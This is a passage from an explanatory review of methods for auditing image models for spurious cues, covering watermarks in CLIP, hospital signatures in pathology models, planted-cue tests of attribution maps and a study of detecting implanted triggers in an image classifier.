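Darbinyan and colleagues also used integrated gradients to score each feature by how much more it depended on the bird's pixels than on the background's. With only the 100 most bird-focused of the 2,048 features, the classifier reached 67.7% accuracy in the worst group. Selecting features this way worsened results for DINOv2, probably because its individual features mix bird and background. The scores also require an outline of the bird in every photo, so the auditor must already have a task in mind.

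### Explaining why two images are similar

A pretrained representation model has no class logit to explain until someone chooses a task, but an auditor can still ask why it gives two images similar feature vectors. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel et al., 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) does this for several released models trained without class labels.

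They measured the similarity of images x and x′ by the dot product of their feature vectors, y = Φ(x) · Φ(x′), and explained it with BiLRP, an extension of LRP. BiLRP gives credit to pairs of parts, one from each image. Its rule for passing relevance down a layer is

Rⱼⱼ′ = Σₖₖ′ (zⱼₖ · zⱼ′ₖ′ / Σⱼⱼ′ zⱼₖ · zⱼ′ₖ′) · Rₖₖ′

Here j and k are units in the lower and upper layer for the first image, j′ and k′ are the corresponding units for the second, and z is a unit's contribution, as in LRP. A program can get the same result faster by computing an LRP map for each feature and combining the maps:

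BiLRP(y) = Σₖ LRP(Φₖ(x)) ⊗ LRP(Φₖ(x′))

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every score in one map by every score in the other. For example, suppose a feature has the value 3 for both of two X-rays. In the first, LRP assigns 2 to the text label and 1 to the lungs. In the second, it assigns all 3 to the label. The pair "label and label" gets 2 × 3 = 6, and the pair "lungs and label" gets 1 × 3 = 3. These sum to 9, the amount this feature adds to the similarity.

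Two photos of 224 by 224 pixels have about 2.5 billion pairs of pixels with one pixel from each photo, so Kauffmann and colleagues added up the scores by patch and drew lines only between the pairs that mattered most.

These similarities also bear on later classifiers. For common kinds of linear classifier, the output is a weighted sum of similarities to the training images:

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ · (Φ(x) · Φ(xᵢ)) + θ

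If text labels make two X-rays similar, the labels enter the classifier's predictions through this sum.

### X-rays matched by their annotations

Kauffmann and colleagues trained a linear classifier for COVID-19 on features from PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP that other researchers had fine-tuned on captioned radiology images. To imitate the shortage of data early in the pandemic, they combined two collections of chest X-rays. One, from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), predates the pandemic and supplied only negative images. The other, hosted on GitHub, supplied all the positive images and some negative ones from many sources.

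| Test images | Balanced accuracy | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| All (70 positive, 70 negative) | 88.6% | 14% |
| GitHub only (70 positive, 25 negative) | 75.2% | 40% |
| NIH only (45 negative) | All correct | 0% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on positive and negative images. A classifier that only recognised the collection, and called every GitHub image positive, would reach 82% overall, so the overall figure is less impressive than it looks. The 40% false positive rate comes from ten errors on 25 images, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 23% and 59%.

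BiLRP attributed the similarity between COVID-positive images mainly to text-like annotations. LRP maps of the finished classifier also highlighted annotations. In the NIH images, these were in the upper right corner, and the classifier used them as evidence against COVID. The negative GitHub images had different annotations, which may explain why the classifier often labelled those images positive.

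The researchers did not erase the annotations and rerun the classifier, so the maps and the pattern of errors are the only evidence for this explanation. The two collections also differ in hospitals and equipment. Because the new training data tied the disease to one collection, a classifier trained without PubMedCLIP might have made similar errors. The case shows that an auditor can come to suspect a cue by examining only the shared model, but not how much PubMedCLIP contributed to the errors.

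### Logos on trucks and people holding fish

Kauffmann and colleagues examined CLIP, SimCLR and Barlow Twins on ordinary photographs and compared them with a model trained on ImageNet's labels. All four models used the ResNet-50 architecture. The researchers trained two linear classifiers on top of each model, one for ImageNet's eight truck classes and another for 16 fish classes.

In CLIP, the similarity between two photos of garbage trucks depended on a watermark in the lower left corner, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins responded to the truck. Anders and colleagues had found the same watermark in their analysis of VGG-16, where pasting it into other photos hardly changed the predictions. For photos of anglers with their catch, CLIP, SimCLR and Barlow Twins all responded to the person and largely ignored the fish. CLIP focused on faces and the other two on bodies.

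The researchers then added a logo to every truck photo in the test set. For the fish, they used an object detector to find photos with people and reweighted the classes so that a person's presence no longer helped predict the species. The table includes the accuracies on fish photos without people, from their supplement.

| Model | Trucks | Trucks, logo on all | Fish | Fish, with people | Fish, without people |
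|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% | 82.5% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% | 78.4% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% | 81.1% |
| Trained on labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% | 81.9% |

The truck result is good evidence because only the logo changed. With the logo, the CLIP classifier made 78 errors on 400 photos, and in 43 of them it called another type of truck a garbage truck. This mistake made up less than 15% of the other models' errors.

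The fish result is weaker. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute the falls from 82.2% to 78.6% for SimCLR and from 83.1% to 75.6% for Barlow Twins to the models' reliance on people in the photos. But SimCLR did just as badly on photos without people, so its fall may come from the different mix of photos. Only Barlow Twins did clearly worse when people were present. CLIP did slightly better when they were present, although its maps highlighted faces.

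There is some further evidence that SimCLR uses the people in photos to classify the fish. On the photos with people, more than 70% of the errors by SimCLR and Barlow Twins assigned the fish to one of the six classes that most often include a person, such as tench and coho, compared with 55.4% for the network trained on labels. Painting out the anglers, or adding one to a photo of a fish alone, would be a more direct test.

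### A better resizing method that hides defects

The study also covers anomaly detection, in which a model learns what normal products look like and flags the rest. The researchers built a simple detector, D2Neighbors, which compares a photo pixel by pixel with photos of products without defects. The greater its distance from the most similar ones, the higher its anomaly score. For bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood, it achieved an average F1 score of 0.92. (F1 combines the share of defects found with the share of alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect.)

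LRP highlighted the defects but also much of the background. To find out why, the researchers inserted a step that converts the photo into frequencies and back. The step leaves the model's output unchanged but lets LRP assign relevance to frequencies, from broad shapes to fine detail. The background relevance came mostly from the finest detail.

They then tested the detector on photos that a better program had shrunk to the input size, smoothing out jagged edges and fine grain. F1 fell to 0.80, and the share of defects that the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%. The smoother photos had lower anomaly scores, so fewer reached the alarm threshold. Resetting the threshold might have recovered some of the loss, but a factory would first have to notice the problem.

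The score for PatchCore, a more advanced detector that uses features from a pretrained network, fell from 0.92 to 0.85. On toothbrushes it fell from 0.89 to 0.64.

### Does the training method or the data produce the cues?

Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that the flaws arise less from the data than from the model and how it learns. SimCLR and Barlow Twins are trained to produce similar features for two crops of the same photo. A person in the middle usually appears in both crops and is enough to match them, so training does little to make the network represent the fish. In CLIP's training, a face or text in a photo often helps match it with its caption.

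These explanations are plausible, but comparing CLIP with the other two models doesn't separate method from data, because CLIP learned from captioned web images while SimCLR and Barlow Twins learned from ImageNet. The network trained on labels is a better comparison for those two because it also learned from ImageNet photos. Its maps highlighted the fish, which suggests that the training method matters. But its training data also included the name of each fish, so this comparison doesn't fully separate method from data either. The theory also doesn't easily explain why SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which learn in similar ways, differ in how much worse they do when people are present.

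The anomaly detectors provide a more controlled test because three versions of D2Neighbors used the same photos and differed only in how they added up the pixel differences.

| Pixel differences added up as | F1 before | F1 with smoother photos |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute values | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Squares | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Fourth powers | 0.91 | 0.83 |

Higher powers give more weight to a few large differences, such as a crack, and less to faint grain across the whole photo. In this case the method clearly affects how fragile the detector is. But D2Neighbors is far simpler than a pretrained representation model, so the result may not carry over.

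In the larger models, the training method and original data together appear to determine how prominently the features describe a logo. The link between the logo and "garbage truck" probably comes from the photos used to train the new classifier. Isolating the effect of the training method would require training models by different methods on the same captioned photos.

### Pathology models that encode the hospital

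Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of stained tissue, and several released models turn patches of scanned slides into feature vectors. Hospitals cut, stain and scan tissue in slightly different ways, which leaves hospital-specific patterns in the images that are unrelated to the disease.

de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, examined ten released models with 2,000 patches, covering five types of cancer and five medical centres. For each patch, they found the 50 patches with the most similar features and calculated a robustness index:

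R = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same centre)

Both counts are totals over all patches. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2, while Phikon-v2 scored 0.74. A linear classifier using Phikon-v2's features identified the centre of 99.3% of patches but the cancer type of only 83.0%. De Jong and colleagues also studied cases where a patch's nearest neighbours led to the wrong diagnosis. For Phikon-v2, the closest neighbours with the wrong diagnosis came from the patch's own centre more than 95% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

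A larger benchmark, PathoROB, covers 28 biological classes and 34 centres. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025) used it to test 20 models in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* and found weaknesses in all of them. On their revised index, which runs from 0 to 1, the results ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, according to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025). BIFOLD, a research institute in Berlin, reports that one classifier in the study confidently labelled a malignant patch normal because the patch came from a hospital it associated with healthy tissue.

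The revised index leaves out many patches, because it counts only neighbours that share either the tissue type or the hospital, but not both. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, propose a score for every patch:

margin = (d_hospital − d_tissue) / (d_hospital + d_tissue)

Here d_tissue is the average distance to the five nearest patches of the same tissue type from other hospitals, and d_hospital is the average distance to the five nearest patches of a different type from the same hospital. If these are 0.2 and 0.3, the margin is (0.3 − 0.2)/(0.3 + 0.2) = 0.2. A negative margin means that the hospital affects the distances more than the tissue type does. The table shows results for some of the 20 models on tumour and normal lymph node tissue. The accuracies come from predicting each patch's label by a vote among its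 nearest neighbours.

| Model | Accuracy, tumour or normal | Accuracy, hospital | Median margin | Patches with a margin of 0 or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 98.8% | 95.7% | 0.20 | 13% |
| CONCH | 97.1% | 95.4% | 0.20 | 23% |
| GenBio-PathFM | 98.3% | 92.7% | 0.19 | 9% |
| UNI | 98.2% | 99.9% | −0.03 | 65% |
| Phikon-v2 | 95.4% | 99.9% | −0.21 | 93% |
| Hibou-L | 97.1% | 100.0% | −0.44 | 99% |
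| DINOv2-B (ordinary photos) | 91.9% | 91.2% | 0.05 | 35% |

CONCH and Hibou-L recognise tumours equally well, but their median margins are at opposite ends of the range. DINOv2-B, which had no special training in pathology, has a higher median margin than 11 of the 20 pathology models, though it is less accurate.

Grisi and colleagues then trained linear classifiers on data in which the hospital increasingly predicted the diagnosis. Models with higher margins lost less accuracy, with rank correlations on three benchmarks of 0.88 to 0.93 for hospitals in the training data and 0.64 to 0.85 for others. An auditor can therefore get a useful warning before anyone builds a diagnostic classifier. Measuring how accurately a patch's neighbours predict its hospital is simpler and may work nearly as well for comparing models, since it ranks them in almost the same order. Both checks require knowing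 which hospital each patch came from, so unlike BiLRP, they cannot reveal a cue that nobody has labelled.

In *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) tested whether classifiers that diagnose whole slides inherit hospital biases from pretrained models. They trained the classifiers on features from six released models, using slides from two hospitals. Hospital and diagnosis were unrelated in some training sets and partly related in others, and at the extreme all slides with one diagnosis came from one hospital. They were always unrelated in the test slides. Accuracy generally fell as the link in the training data grew stronger, but CONCH and KEEP, which had learned from both images and text, lost little accuracy on one breast cancer task. At the extreme, nothing in the training slides favours using biology over hospital to predict the diagnosis, so the difference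 between models probably reflects their features.

Hospitals also have different patients, so differences between them are not always technical. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) avoids this problem by comparing scans of the same tissue from different machines, and still finds that the scanner affects the models. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, however, finds that UNI-v2, Virchow and TITAN were fairly robust to changes in stain and scanner on soft tissue tumours, especially when the training data included a few slides with different stains. The two findings are compatible because a classifier trained on varied slides can learn to ignore scanner information that the model encodes.

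### Turning edited features back into images

*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) presents DiDAE, a program that makes counterfactual images by changing a representation model's features. DiDAE encodes a photo, moves the feature vector along one direction from a precomputed list, and uses an image generator to turn the edited vector into an image. The auditor can compare this image with the original to see what the direction stands for. If the auditor already has a classifier, DiDAE can also rank the directions by how often such edits change the classifier's decision.

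One audit ranked feature directions for a classifier that uses DINOv3 features to tell freight cars from passenger cars. The highest-ranked directions included graffiti, which Neuhaus and colleagues had reported as a spurious cue for "freight car", and a central view down a railway track, a spurious cue that had not been reported before. Editing the track changed the decision in 40 verified cases. The classifier was 96.4% accurate on average across photos with and without this view, so the cue probably causes few errors. The search would miss any cue that doesn't match a listed direction.

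### Agents that propose and test cues

A person still has to interpret these images and think of the next test. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) gives this work to a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent, SAIA, can run the network under audit, find the photos with the highest scores, and generate or edit images. It needs access only to the network's scores.

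SAIA starts with a concept, such as "teacher", and proposes attributes that might raise its score. It tests them by changing one thing at a time, such as the colour of a suit, and then states a conclusion. A separate copy of Claude describes images that should score high or low if the conclusion is right, and an image generator creates images from those descriptions. If the scores of the two groups are too similar, SAIA examines the exceptions and begins another round. It usually stops after two to four rounds.

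SAIA's answers were checked on 130 purpose-built models, each of which combined an object detector with a second network that lowered the score when a chosen attribute was missing. One, for example, gave birds lower scores when they were not on a beach. GPT-4 compared SAIA's conclusions with those of three simpler methods. When the model depended strongly on the attribute, GPT-4 judged SAIA's conclusions closer to the truth 59% to 62% of the time, a modest advantage given that 50% would be a tie.

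Another ten models depended on two attributes. SAIA found both attributes in four of the five models that required them together, but in only one of the five for which either was enough. The agent tends to stop once it has found one explanation. Occlusion has the same difficulty with two watermarks.

The researchers also ran SAIA on two released models. It concluded that CLIP relies on classrooms to recognise teachers and on traditional laboratories to recognise scientists. In YOLOv8, which finds objects in street scenes, pedestrian scores depended on whether there was a crosswalk, and biker scores depended on the viewing angle.

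A classroom is reasonable evidence that somebody is a teacher, because little else in a photo would show it. Relying on a crosswalk to detect pedestrians is more concerning, since a car has to detect people wherever they cross. But the published evidence only shows that scores differ on generated images, and a lower score does not necessarily mean a missed pedestrian. An auditor would need to run the detector on real street photos of people crossing away from a crosswalk and count how many it misses at the threshold used in the car.

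## Experiments with planted cues

When an auditor finds that a network relies on a watermark, nobody knows how many other cues the auditor missed. Experiments with planted cues help to estimate this. Researchers put a spurious cue into the training data, confirm that the network learned it, and then test whether an explanation method, or a person using one, reveals it. They can also run the method on a network that ignores the cue to check for false alarms.

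In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) designed their experiments around a hypothetical engineer who receives a finished network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays. The network relies on a hospital's tag in the images, but the engineer has no reason to look for one.

### Tags, stripes and blurred backgrounds

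The researchers trained networks to estimate a child's stage of growth from X-rays of the hand, to grade arthritis in X-rays of the knee, and to tell ten breeds of dog apart. In each training set they added a cue to the images of only one class, such as "pre-puberty" in the hand X-rays. The cue was a tag with the letters "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. People can easily see the tag and the stripes, but the blur is hard to notice.

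Adding a cue to the training data doesn't guarantee that a network will use it, so the researchers checked with an intervention test. They took images without the cue that the network did not assign to the cue's class j, added the cue, and measured how often the prediction changed to j:

spurious score = P(prediction with the cue = j, given that the prediction without it ≠ j)

If a network changes its prediction to "pre-puberty" for 180 of 200 such X-rays when the tag appears, its score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues counted a network as reliant on a cue if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for all three cues and every class.

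Many natural cues would fall well below 0.85. Even with the Chinese watermark in ImageNet-W, ResNet-50's average probability of "carton" stayed below 10%. The planted cues are therefore much stronger than this watermark and should be easier to find.

### Maps for images with and without the cue

The study tested four kinds of attribution map: the plain gradient; integrated gradients; SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over 50 noisy copies of the image; and guided backpropagation, which drops negative values on the way back through the network. The researchers compared maps using structural similarity, a measure of how alike two pictures look. It is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for random ones. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high.

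| Measure | Maps compared | Desirable score |
|---|---|---|
| Known cue | A reliant network's map for an image with the cue, and an ideal map that highlights only the cue | High |
| Unknown cue | A reliant and a normal network's maps for images without the cue | Low |
| False alarm | A reliant and a normal network's maps for images with the cue | Low |
| False alarm against the ideal map | A normal network's map for an image with the cue, and the ideal map | Low |

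The next table gives the average scores for the tag, with the known-cue score for the blur in the last column.

| Images and method | Known cue | Unknown cue | False alarm | False alarm against the ideal map | Known cue, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands, gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Hands, SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Hands, integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
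| Hands, guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| Knees, gradient | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| Knees, SmoothGrad | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| Knees, integrated gradients | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Knees, guided backpropagation | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| Dogs, gradient | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.29 |
| Dogs, SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
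| Dogs, integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.31 |
| Dogs, guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.35 |

When the image contained the tag, the maps of networks that relied on it resembled the ideal map at least moderately for hands and dogs, and somewhat less for knees. Results for the stripes were similar. For the blur, no method scored above 0.35, even though the image contained the cue and the researchers knew where to look.

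The false alarms are a more serious problem for the visible cues. With the plain gradient on dog photos, the maps of normal networks resembled the ideal map more closely (0.76) than the maps of reliant networks did (0.71), so a viewer could not tell from such a map which kind of network had produced it. Integrated gradients on hands had the widest gap between the two scores, at 0.67 and 0.46. Guided backpropagation had the highest known-cue scores for the tag, but also the most false alarms.

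These scores have two weaknesses. The ideal map is blank except for the tag, so a mostly blank map may resemble it without highlighting the tag. A network with a spurious score below 0.1 might also respond slightly to the tag without changing its label, in which case a map that gives the tag some credit would be correct. A count of how often the tag was the brightest part of the map would be easier to interpret.

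Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the unknown-cue scores that the maps don't reveal a cue when the images lack it. But for three of the four methods the scores are between 0.32 and 0.42, which is only weak similarity on their scale, so the maps of reliant and normal networks did look different. This difference probably wouldn't help an auditor, who has no second network to compare with. Two normal networks with different starting weights might also produce different maps. The scores also don't measure whether people would find a reliant network's map suspicious by itself.

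### Naming a concept or ranking the training images

Adebayo and colleagues also tested concept activation vectors. For the hand X-rays, they defined six concepts from the regions that radiologists examine, such as the wrist, and added the planted cues as concepts too. When they tested for the planted cues directly, the method detected reliance on the tag and the stripes but not on the blur. With only the six medical concepts, the results for reliant and normal networks did not differ significantly. This fits the method's dependence on concepts named in advance, though it doesn't prove that there was no difference. The method gave fewer false alarms than the maps.

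The program ACE is meant to avoid this dependence by cutting images into segments and using those as concepts. In the researchers' test, it isolated the tag in only a quarter of the examples and failed on the stripes and the blur.

The last method they tested, influence functions, ranks the training images by how much each one affects the network's error on a given test image. When the test image had the cue, more of the top-ranked training images also had it if the network relied on the cue than if it didn't. The method worked for all three cues, including the blur, but the auditor needs the training images and has to choose a test image with the cue. A common check on these rankings is whether the top training images belong to the same class as the test image. Networks that relied on the cue did better on this check than normal ones, so it could give an auditor false confidence.

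### What 200 people concluded

For the second part of the study, the researchers recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. The participants rated how likely they would be to recommend each of the networks, which classify dog breeds, for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some saw SmoothGrad maps, concept scores or influential training images, and a control group saw only the predictions. The researchers warned one group of participants about possible spurious cues but did not warn the other. The table gives the median ratings.

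| What participants saw | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Reliant network, no warning | Reliant network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation vectors | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

No explanation method led participants to reject the reliant network unless they were also warned, and even then only users of concept activation vectors rejected it, with a median rating of 2. Participants who had the warning but no explanations still gave it a 4.

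Even without a warning, the explanations lowered the median rating of the reliant network to 3, compared with 4 in the control group. Influential training images probably made people more doubtful in general, because the normal network also got a 3. Users of SmoothGrad and concept activation vectors rated the normal network one point higher than the reliant one, so some of them may have noticed a problem. But a median of 3 would not stop anyone from using the network. The participants were not experienced auditors, and 52 of them had no familiarity with machine learning.

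### Forcing the network to use the cue

A high spurious score shows that adding a tag changes the label, but not that the network uses only the tag. When a tagged X-ray actually shows a young child's hand, the network may also rely on the bones, and a map that highlights them would be correct even though it differs from the ideal map.

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, avoid this problem by making the original content less informative. In a task with two classes, they keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise. They then add the cue according to the new labels. A network that ignores the cue can't expect an accuracy above

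max(r, 1 − r)

With r = 0.5, the new labels are random and this limit is 50%. A network that reaches 95% on a reasonably large test set must therefore be using the cue.

Zhou and colleagues found that an earlier test lacked this precaution. It used photos of dogs and birds whose backgrounds always matched the class. A network that Zhou and colleagues trained on these photos did well when shown only the animal and when shown only the background, which undermines the test designers' assumption that a correct map would highlight only the background. Zhou and colleagues make a similar objection to the benchmark in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019), which had suggested that some methods give more false alarms than others.

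For their own experiment they trained 100 networks, each to separate two similar species of bird. The cue was a watermark, blur, noise, or a change of brightness or hue. It affected only part of the image and appeared in only one class. Seventy of the networks reached an accuracy above 95%. A correct map for these should place nearly all its credit in the region where the cue can appear, and the researchers measured the share that it did place there:

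share = (sum of the absolute scores inside the region) / (sum of the absolute scores in the whole image)

They tested the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP, and none consistently came close to 100%. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of its credit in regions that covered 40% of the image, where random scores would have placed 40%. The remaining 31% of SHAP's credit went to pixels that could hardly have helped the network.

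The methods often assigned more importance to the watermark's region when the watermark was present than when it was absent. Its absence was just as informative, though, because it meant the bird belonged to the other class. SHAP also did better on conspicuous watermarks than on faint ones, which auditors most need help finding.

The researchers also raised r so that the birds became informative again. Suppose r = 0.8 and the network is always right. It would score 50% with neither the bird nor the cue, at most 80% with the bird alone, and 100% with the cue. The cue adds 50 percentage points if it is added first and at least 20 if it is added after the bird, for an average of at least 35. Shapley values use this average, so the cue should get at least 35 of the 50 points, or 70% of the credit. In general, its share should be at least 1.5 − r. SHAP is meant to approximate Shapley values, but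 its maps followed this pattern only for watermarks.

Attention weights did worse at revealing a planted cue. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and "a" in those labelled negative. A network learned to classify the reviews with more than 97% accuracy, which it could do only by using the articles. The articles made up 7.9% of the words but received only 8.6% of the attention.

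Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before any real analysis, developers train a network that is certain to use a known cue and check that their chosen explanation method highlights it. An outside auditor could do the same by fine-tuning a copy of the released network on images with a planted cue.

### A bias that maps did help people find

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, got a better result with a cue that people could see. They recruited 1,150 people online. Each participant studied five images with a classifier's predictions, then predicted its answers for seven new images, and did this three times. Most also saw attribution maps while studying, but nobody saw maps during the tests, so the maps could help only if participants had learned something about the classifier from them.

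One task used a new version of the classifier that separates huskies from wolves by the background. The classifier was wrong on half the examples, so participants who just named the animal would predict its answer correctly only half the time. Another task used two families of leaves that are hard for laypeople to tell apart. The last task used a released ResNet-50 and photos of kit foxes and red foxes, half of which it misclassified. The table shows how often participants correctly predicted the classifier's answer in the third test.

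| Maps shown while studying | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
| Maps unrelated to the classifier | 61.4% | 80.2% | 48.5% |
| Plain gradient | 73.3% | 82.4% | 58.2% |
| Gradient times input | 67.9% | 79.5% | 62.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 73.2% | 85.3% | 58.3% |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0% | 86.3% | 61.4% |
| Occlusion | 78.1% | 82.9% | 55.1% |
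| Grad-CAM | 84.1% | 82.4% | 54.1% |

Across all three tests, Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad significantly improved people's predictions for huskies and wolves. This is stronger evidence than the earlier test with 27 students because different people saw different maps, and the unrelated maps showed that having something extra to look at did not help by itself.

No method helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that a map shows which part of an image the classifier used, but not what mattered about that part. People who learn that it used the background can predict many of its answers about huskies, but knowing that it used a fox's ears isn't enough, because both species have ears and the map doesn't show which shape counts. In support of this, they found that maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike, though they compared only three tasks,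 which also differ in other ways.

The husky result doesn't directly contradict the study of 200 people. Colin's participants saw many wrong predictions, which are a clue, and they had to predict the classifier's answers rather than judge whether it was fit for use. Snow is also a more obvious cue than a blur.

How much a method helped people had little to do with its score on a deletion test similar to the one Achtibat and colleagues used for transformers. If anything, methods with better scores helped slightly less.

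Audio classifiers show a similar gap. In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025) ranked explanation methods by how well they located a sound whose position was known. On drum recordings, SHAP came first in a deletion-type test and last in locating the drum. The researchers also planted a cue by adding coughs to the "happy" clips in a collection of emotional speech. With the coughs, the AUC for "happy" rose from 0.761 to 0.943, so a developer would have seen only an improvement. The researchers use an example clip to illustrate how an explanation of the classifier's output over time can reveal the coughs.

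The choice of method also depends on what the auditor wants from it. *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2020) compared saliency maps on several measures, including false alarms, and found that no method was best on all of them.

### Looking for implanted triggers

Hidden triggers allow a harder test, in which the auditor has no images that contain the cue. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photos so that each of 12 triggers led to a wrong label. Four triggers were small patches, such as a smiley that made the network predict "bullfrog". Four were visual styles, such as the texture of jaguar fur. The other four were ordinary objects, such as a fork, which could make the network predict "cicada". The patches and styles worked on 82% to 100% of validation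 photos, and the objects on 31% to 43%.

The researchers first set an easy task. They gave 16 attribution methods photos that contained a patch and measured how well each method's map matched the patch's position. Most of the methods did little or no better than an edge detector, a simple program that marks outlines in a photo without using the network.

They then tested nine methods that generate images or search for patches that trigger a chosen label, without photos of the trigger. One thousand people looked at the results and chose the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Even with the best methods, people were right less than half the time on average. No method was generally successful with the styles. Showing people the results of all nine methods together gave the highest average, but not by a statistically significant margin.

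In a comparison relevant to screening internal features, pictures generated for the ten neurons that contributed most to a class were less useful than pictures generated for the class itself. Casper and colleagues suggest that a group of neurons usually detects a trigger together, and that many important neurons are unrelated to the trigger.

Real cues may be harder to find than implanted triggers, because networks tend to learn implanted triggers very strongly and an auditor does not have eight options to choose from. But the participants were members of the public who saw a few pictures and could not test their guesses on the network. With only 12 triggers, the exact percentages also depend a lot on which ones the researchers chose.

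### Clustering maps when the cue is known

Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy, which groups similar attribution maps. They trained networks on small image collections in which a cue strongly predicted the class, then used SpRAy to sort the images by the cue. For four of the five collections, they made two versions with different proportions of the cue. In most cases, the rarest combination of class and cue had only ten images. The table shows how many of the images SpRAy put in each group belonged there, as a range from the worst group to the best.

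| Images | Cue | Correct labels within the groups |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured squares | Background brightness | 81.8% to 100% |
| Faces, smiling or not | Opacity of a watermark | 20.0% to 99.4% in one version, no usable groups in the other |
| Faces, blond or not | Gender | No usable groups in either version |
| Tissue, healthy or cancerous | Colour cast of the hospital | 64.5% to 99.8% in one version, usable groups for only one class in the other |
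| Ovarian follicles, two stages | Size of the follicle | 63.4% to 96.5% |

SpRAy worked well only for the squares. Its poor result on watermarks is surprising because its first success was with a source tag. But every face in this experiment had a watermark and only the opacity varied, so the maps didn't divide clearly into images with and without the cue. The groups were also very small. The 20% figure means that SpRAy put 30 images into a group that should have had ten, and only six belonged there.

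Even these results required a lot of manual work. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable groups, so the researchers plotted the maps in two dimensions and drew the groups by hand. They tried many settings, and the choice of network layer mattered most. Because they knew the cue, they could recognise a good plot. Delzer and Bender doubt that somebody without this knowledge would get the same results.

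SpRAy did reveal some patterns that nobody had planted. In the tissue images, it picked out a black bar that covered part of some pictures and appeared in only one class. In the blond faces, it grouped photos by background colour. An auditor would want to test both. The low scores in the table measure how well SpRAy finds one particular cue, so they may understate its value to an auditor who is looking for any cue.

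### Why other auditors succeeded

Lapuschkin and colleagues found the source tag on horse photos without knowing about it beforehand, as Anders and colleagues did with the Chinese characters on cartons. Their studies differed from the planted-cue experiments in several ways that could explain their success, and researchers have tested some of these possible explanations more thoroughly than others.

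The best-tested difference is that these auditors looked at images with the cue. Adebayo and colleagues measured the effect of this difference directly, and Zhou and colleagues' finding that a missing watermark tended to get less credit is consistent with it. A cue can be unknown because the auditor does not suspect it or because the auditor's images do not contain it. Enough of the horse photos had tags for the researchers to notice a cue they did not suspect. The unknown-cue scores are for the harder situation, where no image has the cue. An outsider with a released network and no training data may well be in that situation.

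Explanation methods can fail even when the images contain the cue. The maps of normal networks often resembled those of networks that relied on the cue, and most of the methods that Casper and colleagues tried could barely find a patch in photos that contained it.

The successful auditors also compared many maps. Delzer and Bender's results are a partial test of this approach, and they suggest that grouping maps helps with simple, clearly visible cues and much less with others. But the researchers knew what they were looking for, and they did not compare people who saw grouped maps with people who saw the same maps one at a time, so the results don't show how much the grouping itself contributes.

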